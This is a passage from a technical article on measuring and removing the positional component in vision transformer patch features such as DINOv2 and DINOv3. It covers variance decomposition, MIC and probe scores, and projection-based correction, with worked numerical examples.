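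The pattern's large share of the variance on noise images does not show how large its share is on photographs, but it does not seem to be limited to unusual inputs. Lin and colleagues took the smooth directions they had found on a noise image and measured the variance along them in 500 ordinary photographs. These directions accounted for 53% of the variance of the keys in the base DINOv2 model and 65% in the base DINOv3 model. The positional component may account for much less, because image content also varies along these directions.

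The object-finding program made similar mistakes on photographs and on noise. With keys from different DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, it missed the object and drew a large box along two borders in 34% to 58% of the photographs. When the researchers scaled down the directions found on noise, the rate fell to between 3% and 17%. The directions therefore affect results on ordinary images, but photographs also have their own layout, so this test does not measure how much of the effect is purely positional. Yang and colleagues' random crops address this problem more directly, because the same content appears at many locations. A same-location correlation computed on such crops, or on circularly shifted photographs, would quantify what their maps show.

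## Computing the share of feature variance explained by position

The same-location correlation uses pairs of images, but researchers can also compute the positional share from averages over a whole set of images. They do this with analysis of variance, a standard method for dividing the variation in measurements among its sources. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* applies this method to patch features, adapting Song and Zhong's work on language models, where position means a word's place in a text.

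For location *p* in image *x*, the three-term split introduced earlier is

*f_p(x) = μ + m_p + c_p(x)*,

where *f* is the patch feature, *μ* the overall average, *m* the positional component and *c* the content residual.

### Why the variance splits exactly

To measure how much a feature varies, subtract the overall average and take the squared length of what remains:

*‖f_p(x) − μ‖² = ‖m_p‖² + ‖c_p(x)‖² + 2 m_p · c_p(x)*.

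The last part, the cross term, can be positive or negative for a single patch. Averaged over images, however, it is zero at every location. The positional component *m_p* is the same for all images, so the average of *m_p · c_p(x)* equals *m_p* times the average of *c_p(x)*. That average is zero because *μ* and *m_p* together already contain the location's whole average. This leaves

*average ‖f_p(x) − μ‖² = average ‖m_p‖² + average ‖c_p(x)‖²*,

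with the averages running over all images and locations. The positional share is the first term on the right divided by the left-hand side:

*positional share = average ‖m_p‖² / average ‖f_p(x) − μ‖²*.

The share lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying all features by the same number does not change it. It is the average of the individual channels' shares, weighted by each channel's variance.

### A worked example and its error

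Take one channel, two images and two locations. The channel's values are 3 and 1 in image A, and 5 and −1 in image B, so the overall average is 2.

| | Location 1 | Location 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image A | 3 | 1 |
| Image B | 5 | −1 |
| Average at the location | 4 | 0 |
| Positional component | 2 | −2 |
| Content residual, image A | −1 | 1 |
| Content residual, image B | 1 | −1 |

The positional component has a mean square of 4, and the residuals have a mean square of 1. These add up to 5, which is also the mean squared distance of the original values from 2. The share of variance explained by position is therefore 4/5.

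This naive share is too high because an average over two images still contains half the sum of their contents, and the calculation counts this leftover as position. If the content at a location has variance *C*, the leftover in an average over *n* independent images has variance *C/n*.

We can estimate *C* from the residuals. At location 1, their squares add up to 2, and dividing by *n* − 1 = 1 gives an estimate of 2. Dividing by *n* would give too small a value, because the residuals are measured from an average computed from the same two images. The leftover at location 1 is therefore 2/2 = 1, and location 2 gives the same result. Subtracting 1 from the numerator leaves 3, so the corrected share is 3/5.

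The products from the cross-image correlation give the same number. Measured from the overall average, image A's values are 1 and −1, and image B's are 3 and −3. The products at matching locations are both 3, so their mean is 3. The two methods agree exactly for any number of images, as long as the products cover all pairs of different images. The leftover comes from multiplying an image's content by itself, which doesn't happen when each product uses two different images.

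When every image supplies every location, the correction takes one line:

*corrected share = (n × naive share − 1) / (n − 1)*.

Here that is (2 × 0.8 − 1)/1 = 0.6.

Inverting the formula shows how much error to expect. With *n* images, a true share *s* gives an average estimate of about *s + (1 − s)/n*. A true share of 5% would therefore give an average estimate of about 9.8% with 20 images, 7.1% with the 45 micrographs that *AutoRASOR* used for its averaged similarity maps, and 5.02% with 5,000 images.

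The correction assumes independent images. Five thousand frames from 50 videos may contain little more independent content than 50 photographs, so the leftover would be far larger than 1/5,000 of the content variance. Multiplying features only between frames from different videos avoids this problem. A corrected share can be slightly negative when the true share is close to zero. Setting negative values to zero in each channel would bring back some of the upward error.

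A smaller problem is that the overall average comes from the same images. The correction subtracts slightly too much if there are only a few images and they differ a lot as wholes, for instance in brightness. This hardly matters with thousands of images.

### Which shares have been published

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* compared two base-size, 12-layer models, computing the decomposition at every layer on 5,000 images from the ImageNet validation set. The models were ViT-B/16, which was trained on labels and divides an image into 14 by 14 patches, and DINOv2-B/14 with four registers, which had a grid of 16 by 16 patches. With 5,000 images, even the naive share would be at most 0.02 percentage points too high.

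They measured how much position and content contribute to attention scores, a quantity they call energy, but did not publish the share of feature variance explained by position. Because a score multiplies a query by a key, it contains terms for content with content, position with position, and content with position. In both models, most of the energy was in the terms involving content, and DINOv2 had more in the mixed term than the supervised model.

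These energies cannot be substituted for the positional share. Suppose position accounts for 10% of the variance in the directions that an attention head uses, for both queries and keys, and leave out the overall average. Energy is the square of a product, so the position–position term would account for only about 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of it. The content–content term would account for 81%, and the two mixed terms for 9% each. A head may also ignore some directions, and any positional variance in those directions would add to the share but not to the energy.

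*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also comes close to computing the share of variance explained by position, but its appendix on position reports only ranks and classification accuracy. The researchers averaged the features of DINOv2-B with four registers at each location over 1 million ImageNet images. They also trained a linear classifier to recognise a patch's location and took its weights as a second estimate of the positional directions. The two estimates had similar ranks, and the researchers used the weights from then on. They could have computed the share from the averages but not from the weights, because a classifier can compensate for a weak signal with large weights.

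Two of their other results suggest that position is not the largest source of variation within an image. When they ran PCA on single images, position lined up with roughly the third to fifth components. This only loosely limits position's share of the variance, since a third component can explain up to a third of it. They also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each feature as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Three of the 32,000 entries were active throughout the dataset, though relatively weakly, and they marked the left, right and bottom of the image.

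Position came first in the pooled PCA on the *DVT* project page, but that is no contradiction, because pooling favours positional patterns.

Cuttano and colleagues write that positional components account for "a substantial amount of variance" in DINOv3's features, but they give no figure. They infer this from how well patches match across images when only the leading PCA components are kept. Nobody appears to have published the share of variance explained by position for the patch features of DINO, MAE, CLIP or DeiT either.

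Lin and colleagues' *κ* avoids the small-sample error, but it describes attention keys on noise images, so it does not show how much of the variance in the patch features of photographs position explains.

### The dimension of the positional component

The decomposition also gives the shape of the positional component. Each location has one positional vector, so a 14 by 14 grid gives 196 points in 768 dimensions. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* applies PCA to these points alone and plots them along the first three components, colouring each by its location in the image.

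In DINOv2, the cloud was a nearly flat sheet at every layer, and patches that were neighbours in the image were also neighbours on the sheet. In the supervised model, the sheet had collapsed towards a line by layer 5, and neighbouring patches no longer stayed together. This held from five viewing angles, so the line is not a sheet seen edge-on.

The plot shows the shape formed by the positional vectors but not their size. If we divided every positional vector by 100, the plot would look the same, but a small positional share of the variance would fall by a factor of about 10,000. Positional vectors that form a perfect sheet could therefore account for most of the feature variance or almost none. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of supervision, because the two models differ in training data, patch size and registers.

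A positional component can be called "two-dimensional" because it depends on two coordinates or because its vectors span only two dimensions. A component that changes smoothly across the image always forms some kind of surface, but that surface may span many dimensions. For example, if a network encodes the horizontal coordinate as sines and cosines at ten wavelengths, the positional vector follows a single curve as a patch moves from left to right, but that curve can span 20 dimensions. The positional vectors of a 14 by 14 grid can span at most 195 dimensions, one fewer than the number of locations, because the vectors add up to zero.

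To count directions, researchers look at the eigenvalues of the positional vectors' covariance matrix. There are several ways to turn these into one number. Suppose the eigenvalues are 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1:

- The ordinary rank counts the eigenvalues above zero, which gives 5. Even tiny amounts of leftover content can raise it.
- The stable rank divides their sum by the largest, which gives 10/4 = 2.5.
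- The participation ratio divides the square of their sum by the sum of their squares, which gives 100/28, or about 3.6.
- Four directions are enough to hold 90% of the variance.

Fel and colleagues used the stable rank, which was high in DINOv2's early layers and fell with depth to about 2 in the last layers. They compared the early layers to place cells, brain cells that each respond to a particular location, because different positions have different directions. In the last layers, one direction could encode the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one.

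This does not necessarily contradict the flat sheets in DINOv2's early layers. The plot shows only three components, so the sheets may be just the most prominent part of a positional component that extends in many more directions.

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) also reports many positional directions in early layers. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the features entering the third layer of four base models with added position vectors, including DINO and a supervised model. In each model, they found 18 to 24 dictionary entries that responded mainly to particular rows or columns. The supervised model had ten for rows and ten for columns, most of which covered one or two adjacent rows or columns. Together, these entries divided the grid like a coordinate system.

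A set of bands that switch on and off takes more directions than two ramps, but far fewer than one per patch. If the positional component is the sum of a row part and a column part, a 14 by 14 grid needs at most 13 + 13 = 26 directions instead of 195. The number of dictionary entries does not give the rank, because several entries can point in similar directions.

A grid pattern, like the fine patterns that Yang and colleagues saw in DINOv2's deep layers, can still occur in the last layers when the stable rank is about 2. For example, if two ramps each account for 45% of the positional variance and a grid pattern spread over several directions accounts for the remaining 10%, the stable rank is 100/45, or about 2.2.

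Leftover content can also distort these measures, especially when the positional share is small. With 5,000 images, it makes up only about 0.4% of the estimated positional variance if the true share is 5%, but about a sixth if the true share is 0.1%. Because content varies in many directions, it can then make the positional component appear to have more dimensions than it does. As with the share, the remedy is to split the images in half, compute the positional vectors for each half, and build the covariance matrix from products between the halves.

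Two dimensions can be consistent with the correction that Cuttano and colleagues use for DINOv3-Large, which removes 500 of the 1,024 possible directions. They chose 500 for its effect on segmentation accuracy, not by measuring how many dimensions position occupies. They also took the directions from the features of a single noise image, which vary with the noise as well as with location, so many of the 500 may have little to do with position.

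### What a probe on the content residual can show

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* checks the decomposition with a linear classifier that predicts a patch's exact location. For DINOv2, the classifier chooses among 256 locations, using 1.28 million patches from the 5,000 images. It did far better than chance at every layer on the full features, but no better than chance on the content residuals. The researchers interpret the chance-level result as confirmation that the decomposition removed the positional information.

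The best linear classifier must ignore the residuals and guess, because subtracting the location averages has made the average residual zero at every location. The classifier gives each location *k* a weight vector *w_k* and scores a patch by the dot product of *w_k* with its residual. When all weights are zero, a small change to *w_k* can improve the fit only if the average residual at location *k* differs from the average over all locations. Both averages are zero, so no small change helps. The training objective is convex, so weights that no small change can improve are the best possible.

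In this experiment, subtracting the averages guarantees the exact result, because the researchers trained and scored the classifier on the same patches they used to compute those averages. The check can reveal a programming mistake, such as subtracting the averages in the wrong order, but it cannot show that the residuals contain no positional information.

For example, the classifier would miss the positional information in a channel whose residual is either 1 or −1 at the left edge and either 3 or −3 at the right edge, with both signs equally common. The residual averages zero at both edges, so a linear classifier learns nothing from it. But the squared residual is 1 on the left and 9 on the right, so it always identifies the edge.

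The effect of position on a feature can also depend on the image's content. A channel might be high on the left and low on the right in bright photographs, and the other way round in dark ones. If bright and dark photographs are equally common, the effect cancels in the average and falls entirely into the content residual. Combining this channel with a second one that encodes brightness would still reveal which side a patch is on. The linear classifier cannot combine them in this way, but the later layers of a transformer could because they are not linear.

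A stronger check is to train a small non-linear network on the residuals, or to give the linear classifier the squares and products of channels, and then test it on new images. If it can predict position, the residuals still contain positional information. Failure would be stronger evidence that the information is gone than a failure in the original test, although another method might still detect some.

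Mannes and colleagues found that a linear classifier can also locate patches after most of the visible positional structure is removed. They set the row and column entries of their autoencoders to zero and added back the part of each feature that the autoencoder had not reproduced. Nearby patches then resembled each other only slightly more than distant ones, but the classifier still identified the exact location of 57% to 93% of patches, depending on the model.

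### Choices that change the share

Two people can measure the same model correctly and still get different shares, because the share depends on how they prepare the features.

Scaling the channels can change the share considerably. Suppose one channel has a variance of 100 and position explains 20% of it, while nine others each have a variance of 1 and position explains 2%. The positional variance is then 20.18 out of 109, a share of 18.5%. If we first divide each channel by its standard deviation, every channel counts equally and the share falls to 3.8%. If position instead explained 2% of the high-variance channel and 20% of the others, scaling would raise the share. The unscaled share suits methods that use plain dot products, and the scaled share suits methods that standardise the channels first.

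Some published pipelines apply a normalisation that depends on location. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses DINOv2-B features normalised this way as targets for an image generator. If the normalisation subtracts each location's own average, it removes the positional component, and the share becomes zero however large it was in the original features.

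In the same paper, 563 of the 768 directions are needed to hold 90% of the variance of these normalised features. The average direction holds 0.13%. If the variance of the unnormalised features is similarly spread out, a positional share of 1% split evenly between two directions would give each of them nearly four times the average. Position can therefore be prominent in a PCA picture even if it explains a small share of the variance.

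High-norm outliers usually add more to the total variance than to the positional component, because their locations vary from image to image. For example, if position accounts for 6% of the variance of ordinary patches, and the content variance added by outliers makes up a third of the new total, position's share falls to 4%. If outliers occur more often in certain locations, such as the corners, they can add to the positional component and partly offset this fall.

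It is unclear whether outliers contain less positional information than other patches. The main comparison by Baxevanakis and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that they do. But in an appendix, they tested a position classifier on patches above successively higher norm thresholds and found more positional information in patches with larger norms. It therefore makes sense to compute the share both with and without outliers. Excluding them leaves some locations with fewer patches than others, so each location then needs equal weight and its own correction for leftover content.

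Layer normalisation, a step inside every transformer, shrinks the positional part of a feature when the content in that feature is strong. It subtracts the mean of the feature's channels and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale to each channel. *Configuring Data Augmentations to Reduce Variance Shift in Positional Embedding* (2024) describes this effect in the first layer, where a larger variance in the patch embedding reduces the contribution of the position vector. Suppose the position vector has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the patch embedding. If the patch embedding has a variance of 3, normalisation divides the sum by 2. If it has a variance of 15, normalisation divides the sum by 4, so the position vector ends up half as large as in the first case.

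Scaling features to length one has a similar effect. *DINO-KNN* does this to DINOv3's features both before and after removing the positional directions. Neither operation is linear, so no formula converts a share measured before normalisation into one measured after it. The share has to be measured on the features that the application uses.

Subtracting each image's mean feature also changes the share, because it removes differences between whole images, such as overall brightness or subject. It leaves the positional component intact, since that component averages to zero over the grid. If position holds 5% of the variance and differences between whole images hold 35%, the share rises to 5/65, or 7.7%. The calculation should exclude the class token and registers. They have no location, and each has its own typical value, which would be counted as a positional effect.

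The set of images affects both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction. Uniform micrographs, like noise, raise the share because their content varies less, and photographic composition can add to the positional component. To avoid the effect of composition, Mannes and colleagues shuffle each image's patch embeddings among the locations while leaving the position signal in place. The location averages then no longer depend on how people frame their pictures, but shuffled photographs are unusual inputs, which is also a concern with noise.

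## Scoring position by correlation and regression

Yang and colleagues measured position in DINOv2's features with the maximal information coefficient, a correlation measure, and got 0.44. Pawlowsky and colleagues got 0.86 for the small version of the model with a positional probe. Both scores run up to 1 and rise when features and patch coordinates are more closely related, but they measure different things. Like most published numbers about position in DINOv2's features, neither is the fraction of feature variance that position explains.

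### The maximal information coefficient

An ordinary correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so it misses a channel that is high at both edges of the image and low in the middle. Reshef and colleagues (2011), in *Detecting Novel Associations in Large Data Sets*, designed the maximal information coefficient (MIC) to pick up relationships of almost any shape. To compute it for one channel and the horizontal coordinate *x*, plot every patch as a point, with *x* on one axis and the channel's value on the other. Then divide the plot into columns and rows and calculate the mutual information

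*I = Σ pᵢⱼ log₂( pᵢⱼ / (pᵢ pⱼ) )*,

where *pᵢⱼ* is the fraction of points in the cell at column *i* and row *j*, and *pᵢ* and *pⱼ* are the fractions in the whole column and the whole row. *I* is zero if knowing a point's column does not help to predict its row. MIC is the best result over all ways of dividing the plot into *a* columns and *b* rows with fewer than *B* cells in total:

*MIC = max I / log₂ min(a, b)*.

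The denominator is the largest value *I* can take for that number of columns and rows, so the result lies between 0 and 1. For a left-to-right ramp, two columns and two rows are enough to give an MIC of 1. Half the points are in the left column and lower row, and the other half are in the right column and upper row, so the mutual information is one bit, which is the maximum for this grid.

A patch feature has hundreds of channels and a patch has two coordinates, so Yang and colleagues combined many such values into one score:

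*score = ½ [ max over c of MIC(f_c, x) + max over c of MIC(f_c, y) ]*,

where *f_c* is channel *c*. The best channel for *x* and the best channel for *y* therefore determine the whole result. They used 100 random ImageNet images and set *B* to the number of patches raised to the power 0.6, which is about 76 for a 37 by 37 grid. The idea came from research on text: *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) uses mutual information to find neurons whose activity depends on a word's place in the input.

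DINOv2's original features scored 0.44. After Yang and colleagues split the features into separate terms, the location term scored 0.54 and the meaning term 0.22. We would expect this order if the split worked, but the researchers call the numbers only "empirical indicators", and there are several reasons to be careful with them.

MIC is above zero even for unrelated variables when the number of points is limited. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *An improved algorithm for the maximal information coefficient and its application*, ran the standard algorithm on pairs of independent variables and got an average of 0.105 with 1,000 points and 0.073 with 2,000. A 37 by 37 grid has 1,369 points, so a channel unrelated to position would typically score about 0.09. Judging by the spread they report, the highest score among 768 such channels would be roughly 0.12.

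The layout of the photographs probably adds more than chance does. Yang and colleagues seem to have scored each image separately and averaged the results, since *B* depends on the number of patches in a single feature map. If a dog fills the left half of a photograph, a channel that responds to dogs has an MIC of 1 with *x* in that photograph, with or without a position encoding. A different channel may score highest in the next photograph. The meaning term's 0.22 gives some idea of how much layout and chance can contribute, although the split may also have left some of the fixed pattern in that term.

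A MIC score of 0.44 also has no fixed translation into variance explained, so it does not mean "44% of the best channel". Reshef and colleagues encouraged this kind of reading because MIC roughly matched the fraction of variance explained for many kinds of curve in their simulations, a property they called equitability. Kinney and Atwal (2013), in *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient*, then proved that no non-trivial measure can satisfy the definition of equitability that Reshef and colleagues had given.

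MIC is also unaffected by the scale of a channel's values, because it uses only their rank order. Multiplying or dividing a ramp by 100 therefore leaves the score the same, though it may move the positional share between almost zero and almost one.

### The positional probe

A positional probe predicts a patch's horizontal coordinate as a weighted sum of all its channels plus a constant, *x̂ = w · f + b*, and uses another set of weights for the vertical coordinate. Pawlowsky and colleagues scaled the coordinates to run from 0 to 1 across the image. They repeated the fit six times per image, each time with a different random 2.5% of the patches, and averaged the scores on the remaining patches over each set of 100 images. The score is

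*R² = 1 − Σ(x − x̂)² / Σ(x − x̄)²*,

where *x̄* is the average coordinate of the scored patches. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0.

The small DINOv2 model's score of 0.86 on micrographs means that the probe leaves 14% of the variance in patch coordinates unexplained. Coordinates spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.29, so the typical error is about 0.11, or 11% of the image's width. On a grid 50 patches wide, that is five or six patches. The probe can therefore locate a patch roughly, but it usually cannot identify the exact patch.

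This score measures only left-right and up-down position. A channel that changes from centre to edge has the same values on the left as on the right, so by itself it does not help predict *x* or *y*. Pawlowsky and colleagues therefore also fitted probes to diagonal and radial ramps. Probes using all of DINOv2's channels reached an *R²* of about 0.8 or more on each of these targets.

When 2.5% of the patches are sampled at random for fitting, a scored patch is on average only about three patches from the nearest one used for fitting, so a probe might do well by interpolating between neighbours that look alike. Keeping whole regions of the image out of the fit hardly changed the scores. Penalising large weights also made little difference, and a small non-linear network showed the same trends as the linear probe.

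### Negative scores and random targets

*R²* is the square of a correlation only when the probe is scored on the data used to fit it. On other patches it can be negative, which means the probe's errors are larger than they would be if it always guessed the average. Suppose three patches have coordinates 0, 0.5 and 1, and the probe predicts 1, 1.5 and 2. The predictions are perfectly correlated with the true coordinates, but the squared errors add up to 3 and the squared distances from the average add up to 0.5, so *R²* is 1 − 3/0.5 = −5. As Pawlowsky and colleagues note, a negative score does not mean the features encode position backwards.

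Such scores are common when the features do not predict position. The micrographs were 600 to 800 pixels on a side, so 2.5% of their patches is only about 44 to 81, while the small model has 384 channels. With more weights than patches, a linear probe can fit any set of targets perfectly, including random ones, and the fitted weights then add errors on other patches. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) derives the size of these errors when the program chooses the smallest weights that fit. For *p* independent channels of equal variance and *n* fitted patches, the result implies an *R²* of about −*n*/(*p* − *n*) for unpredictable targets, which is −0.19 with 60 patches and 384 channels. Channels in real networks are correlated, which can make the errors larger. The ALiBi version of DINOv2 scored −0.06 on micrographs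 and −0.91 on noise.

Pawlowsky and colleagues also replaced the ramp with a random number for each patch and found low scores for DINOv2, DINOv3 and the ALiBi version. This confirms that they did not, for instance, score the probes on the patches used for fitting, where even random targets would give an *R²* of 1. However, the test is easy to pass, because a probe cannot predict an independent random number assigned to a patch it has never seen. The score should therefore be low whether or not the features contain position.

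Checking probes this way comes from language research, where the usual control is stricter. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe flexible enough to memorise words can then predict the random labels in new sentences. Selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one, shows how much memorising could have helped. *Refit the Probe* (2026) preserves more of the labels' structure by exchanging whole sequences of labels between inputs. This would change nothing for patch coordinates, because every image has the same ones.

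The random numbers do not rule out that smooth changes in the image's content could produce a high score. The ALiBi version, which scores about zero on the same micrographs, is the better control for this possibility.

### Applying one image's probe to another

Suppose a micrograph shows coarse powder on the left and fine powder on the right. A channel that responds to grain size would predict *x* in this image, including for patches left out of the fit, even in a network without position encoding. The probe's weights would fail on another micrograph where the grains are arranged differently. A probe's score on the image it was fitted to therefore can't show whether the features contain a ramp that is the same in every image.

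Pawlowsky and colleagues therefore fitted a probe to one random micrograph and applied it, with its weights unchanged, to other images. They averaged the results over 100 random samples:

| Model | Same micrograph, other patches | Another micrograph | A texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| ALiBi version | 0.00 | −0.71 | −0.56 |

Of DINOv2's three scores, only 0.59 and 0.49 are evidence that the pattern is independent of the image. If feature values along a direction increase from left to right in one micrograph, they mostly do so in another, and less so in photographs of cloth or brick.

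If the images shared a layout, transfer alone would not show that the positional pattern is independent of image content. But the ALiBi version's negative scores suggest that the micrographs had little common layout for a probe to use.

The two micrographs may differ in overall brightness or material, which would shift all the predictions for the second image by the same amount. A shift of 13% of the image's width would alone lower *R²* by 0.21, the full difference between 0.80 and 0.59, even if the ramp were identical in both images. That difference therefore can't be treated as the image's contribution. Subtracting each image's mean feature before fitting would remove such shifts without affecting the positional component.

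The weights also come from a few dozen patches of a single material. They may rely on combinations of channels in which that material's variations happen to cancel but another material's would not. A probe fitted to patches from many micrographs would need weights that work for all of them, and with enough data it should do at least as well on new micrographs. So 0.59 is better treated as a lower limit on how well a linear probe can predict position from DINOv2's features across micrographs.

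### Ramp channels and redundancy

Pawlowsky and colleagues also fitted probes to each channel separately. Most of DINOv2's channels scored low, but a few were nearly pure ramps, and these were the same channels on micrographs and textures. They produce the fixed gradients described earlier for a satellite photograph and a nickel alloy, and the researchers attribute part of the transfer between images to them.

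Single-channel scores are easier to relate to variance than the score for all channels together. With one channel, *R²* is close to the squared correlation between the channel and the ramp. Squared correlation is symmetric, so a score of 0.9 means that about 90% of the channel's variance within the image follows the ramp. The score doesn't show how large that channel's variance is compared with the others'.

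Removing these few channels does not solve the problem, because they are not the only source of positional information. Setting the four most positional channels of the small model to zero lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.84 on micrographs, from 0.71 to 0.67 on textures and from 0.89 to 0.88 on noise. The other 380 channels thus contain nearly enough positional information to replace those four.

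Channels can together predict position well even when none of them looks positional. Suppose 100 channels each contain the same faint ramp, visible as a slight tilt at most, which makes up 5% of the channel's variance, and the rest of each channel is independent noise. The ratio of ramp variance to noise variance in one channel is 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. When a probe averages the channels, the ramp remains but much of the noise cancels, so the ratio rises to 100 × 0.053 = 5.3. Given enough patches to fit the probe, its *R²* is 5.3/6.3, or 0.84.

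Pawlowsky and colleagues found a similar pattern in DINOv2, where the single-channel scores decrease towards the end of the network while the score for all channels together stays about the same.

Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues (2025) also had to remove positional information repeatedly in *Franca*, an openly published model built on DINOv2's design. They trained a linear predictor of the two patch coordinates, removed the two feature directions it used, and trained another predictor on what remained. The prediction error typically stopped changing within nine rounds, by which point they had removed up to 18 directions. This is consistent with redundancy, but the number of rounds does not measure it exactly. A predictor uses the direction that best separates position from content, which may differ from the direction of the ramp itself, so removing a single ramp can take more than one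 round.

The four channels could still be important even though zeroing them lowers the probe's score only slightly. If they hold most of the positional variance, removing them would noticeably change dot products and PCA pictures while barely affecting the probe. The probe's score therefore indicates the channels' importance only for methods that, like the probe, learn their own weights for the remaining channels.

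### Where the scores and the share disagree

These measures can give very different results. In the earlier constructed example, where one of 384 independent channels of equal variance is a perfect left-to-right ramp, a probe predicts *x* with an *R²* of 1, but the share is only 0.26%. MIC with *x* is also 1, because it takes the best channel. If a vertical ramp replaced one of the other channels, both scores would be perfect for both coordinates, with a share of 0.52%.

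The probe can recover the ramp reliably only if it is fitted to at least as many patches as there are channels. With fewer patches, many sets of weights fit equally well, and the set with the smallest weights spreads the prediction over all the channels. Hastie and colleagues' formula then gives an *R²* of about *n*/*p*, so 60 patches would give 60/384, or 0.16, instead of 1.

We can therefore infer a little more from DINOv2's 0.86 than that position is present somewhere. If the channels stay independent but the ramp is stronger, the researchers' more general formula gives a score of 0.86 for a probe fitted to 60 patches when the ramp's variance is about ten times that of an ordinary channel. Two ramps of that strength, one for each coordinate, would have a share of about 5%. This is not an estimate for DINOv2, because the content of a uniform micrograph may vary along far fewer than 384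 directions, which makes the ramp easier to find, and the positional component may include patterns that a ramp does not resemble. But the score does depend on the number of fitted patches, and a probe fitted to thousands of them could reach 0.86 with a much weaker ramp.

A high score can accompany a small practical effect. Cuttano and colleagues removed the positional directions they had estimated from DINOv2's features and tested how often the model matched a point on one object to the right place on another. Accuracy improved by at most 0.3 percentage points, from starting values between 34.4% and 66.8% depending on how close a match had to be to count as correct. The photographs had plenty of content to compare, so the positional term may have been too small to change many matches, even though a probe could detect it.

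The second case is the opposite. On a grid of 32 by 32 patches, one channel alternates between a positive and a negative value like the squares of a chessboard, in the same places in every image. This channel has a variance of 383, and each of the other 383 channels has a variance of 1 and no relation to location, so position explains half of the total variance. But every row and column has as many positive patches as negative ones. The channel's average is therefore the same at every *x* and every *y*, and a linear probe can do no better than predict the middle of the image. Its *R²* would be about 0, or slightly negative after fitting to a small number of patches.

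MIC can detect curves and oscillations, but it fails here too because Yang and colleagues compare each channel with *x* and *y* separately. Knowing only a patch's column leaves the two values equally likely. MIC would detect vertical stripes, however. If each column of a 37 by 37 patch grid has the opposite value from its neighbours, a MIC grid with 37 columns and two rows separates the values perfectly, and its 74 cells are just within the limit of 76. MIC with *x* would be about 1, while the linear probe would still score about 0.

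A non-linear probe would also do poorly in the chessboard case. The channel has only two values, so at best it narrows a patch's location to half the grid. A classifier that guesses the exact patch would be right once in 512 guesses instead of once in 1,024. *Excess Separability* (2026), which concerns probes for language models, warns that a low linear score is weak evidence that a property is absent. The warning is especially relevant to the fine grids that Yang and colleagues saw in DINOv2's deep layers, since a probe for coordinates may respond mainly to any ramps that accompany the grids.

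| Measure | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| MIC, best channel | Ramps, curves and stripes in a single channel; also the layout of the photograph | Position spread thinly over many channels; chessboard patterns; the size of the pattern |
| Probe, same image | Left-right and up-down position in any linear combination of channels; also gradual changes in the image | Radial patterns, stripes and grids; whether the pattern is the same in other images |
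| Probe, another image | Position encoded in the same way in both images | Radial patterns, stripes and grids; some real position, if the images' average features differ |
| Positional share | Any pattern that stays in place, in proportion to its variance | Weak patterns that a classifier could still use; effects of position that cancel across images |

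## Removing the positional component and measuring what changes

If the positional component is separate from content, removing it should leave a network's features at least as useful for recognising things. If accuracy falls on a task where location is irrelevant, the removed component must also have included some content.

The effect of removing the positional component depends on the task as well as the features. Programs that match patches by dot product or nearest neighbour use the features as they are, so a positional component affects every comparison. A trained linear layer can learn weights near zero for the positional directions. Removal should therefore help matching most and make little difference to linear layers.

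Most of the scores below are mean intersection over union (mIoU), given as a percentage. The intersection over union for a class is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. mIoU is the average over all classes.

### Projecting out directions found on noise

Cuttano and colleagues correct DINOv3's features in four steps:

1. Run the network on an image of random noise. With DINOv3-Large and a 1,024-pixel image, this gives 4,096 patch features of 1,024 numbers each, which form the rows of a table *F₀*.
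2. Compute the singular value decomposition *F₀ = UΣVᵀ*. The columns of *V* are directions at right angles to one another, sorted by how strongly the noise features extend along them.
3. Keep the first 500 columns as a matrix *B*.
4. Replace every feature *f* of a real image with *f − BBᵀf*, which has no component along any of those 500 directions.

The first three steps happen only once, so the correction costs one matrix multiplication per image.

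Projection removes the positional component along with any image content in the same direction. Suppose one channel contains a ramp from −2 at the left edge to 2 at the right, plus 1 for metal or −1 for a pore. A metal patch has the value −1 at the left edge and 3 at the right. Subtracting the ramp leaves 1 for metal and −1 for a pore at every position. Projecting out the channel gives 0 for both materials.

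The main test was in-context segmentation from a single example on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object categories.

| Treatment of DINOv3-Large features | mIoU on COCO |
|---|---|
| None | 54.5 |
| Average of 4 views | 55.7 |
| Average of 12 views | 56.5 |
| Projection, 1 noise image | 57.6 |
| Projection, 5 calibration images | 57.7 |
| Projection, 10 calibration images | 57.7 |

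Cuttano and colleagues also added the projection to a DINOv3 version of GF-SAM, a different method that uses matched points to prompt a separate segmentation model. The score rose on all nine datasets, and the average went from 47.0 to 48.8. They chose the number of directions to remove using COCO's training images and used the same number for every dataset, so tuning cannot explain the gains on the other datasets.

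Five hundred directions is a lot for a pattern that Cuttano and colleagues describe as low-dimensional. They conclude from the stable accuracy that the removed directions contain no meaningful content, but accuracy may also be stable because the features are redundant. Removing 500 directions at random would typically change the cosine similarity of two perpendicular features by only about 0.03, and that of more similar features by less. The improvement is better evidence for their conclusion than the stable accuracy is, because there is no reason to expect random removal to help.

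Removing positional information might not explain all of the improvement. Step 2 does not subtract the mean before the decomposition, so the leading direction is probably close to the average noise feature. If real features share much of that average, removing it could change which patches match best, even without any positional pattern. One control would be to remove only this average. Another would be to average the features of many noise images at each location, which cancels most of the response to the noise, and then project out the leading directions of these averages.

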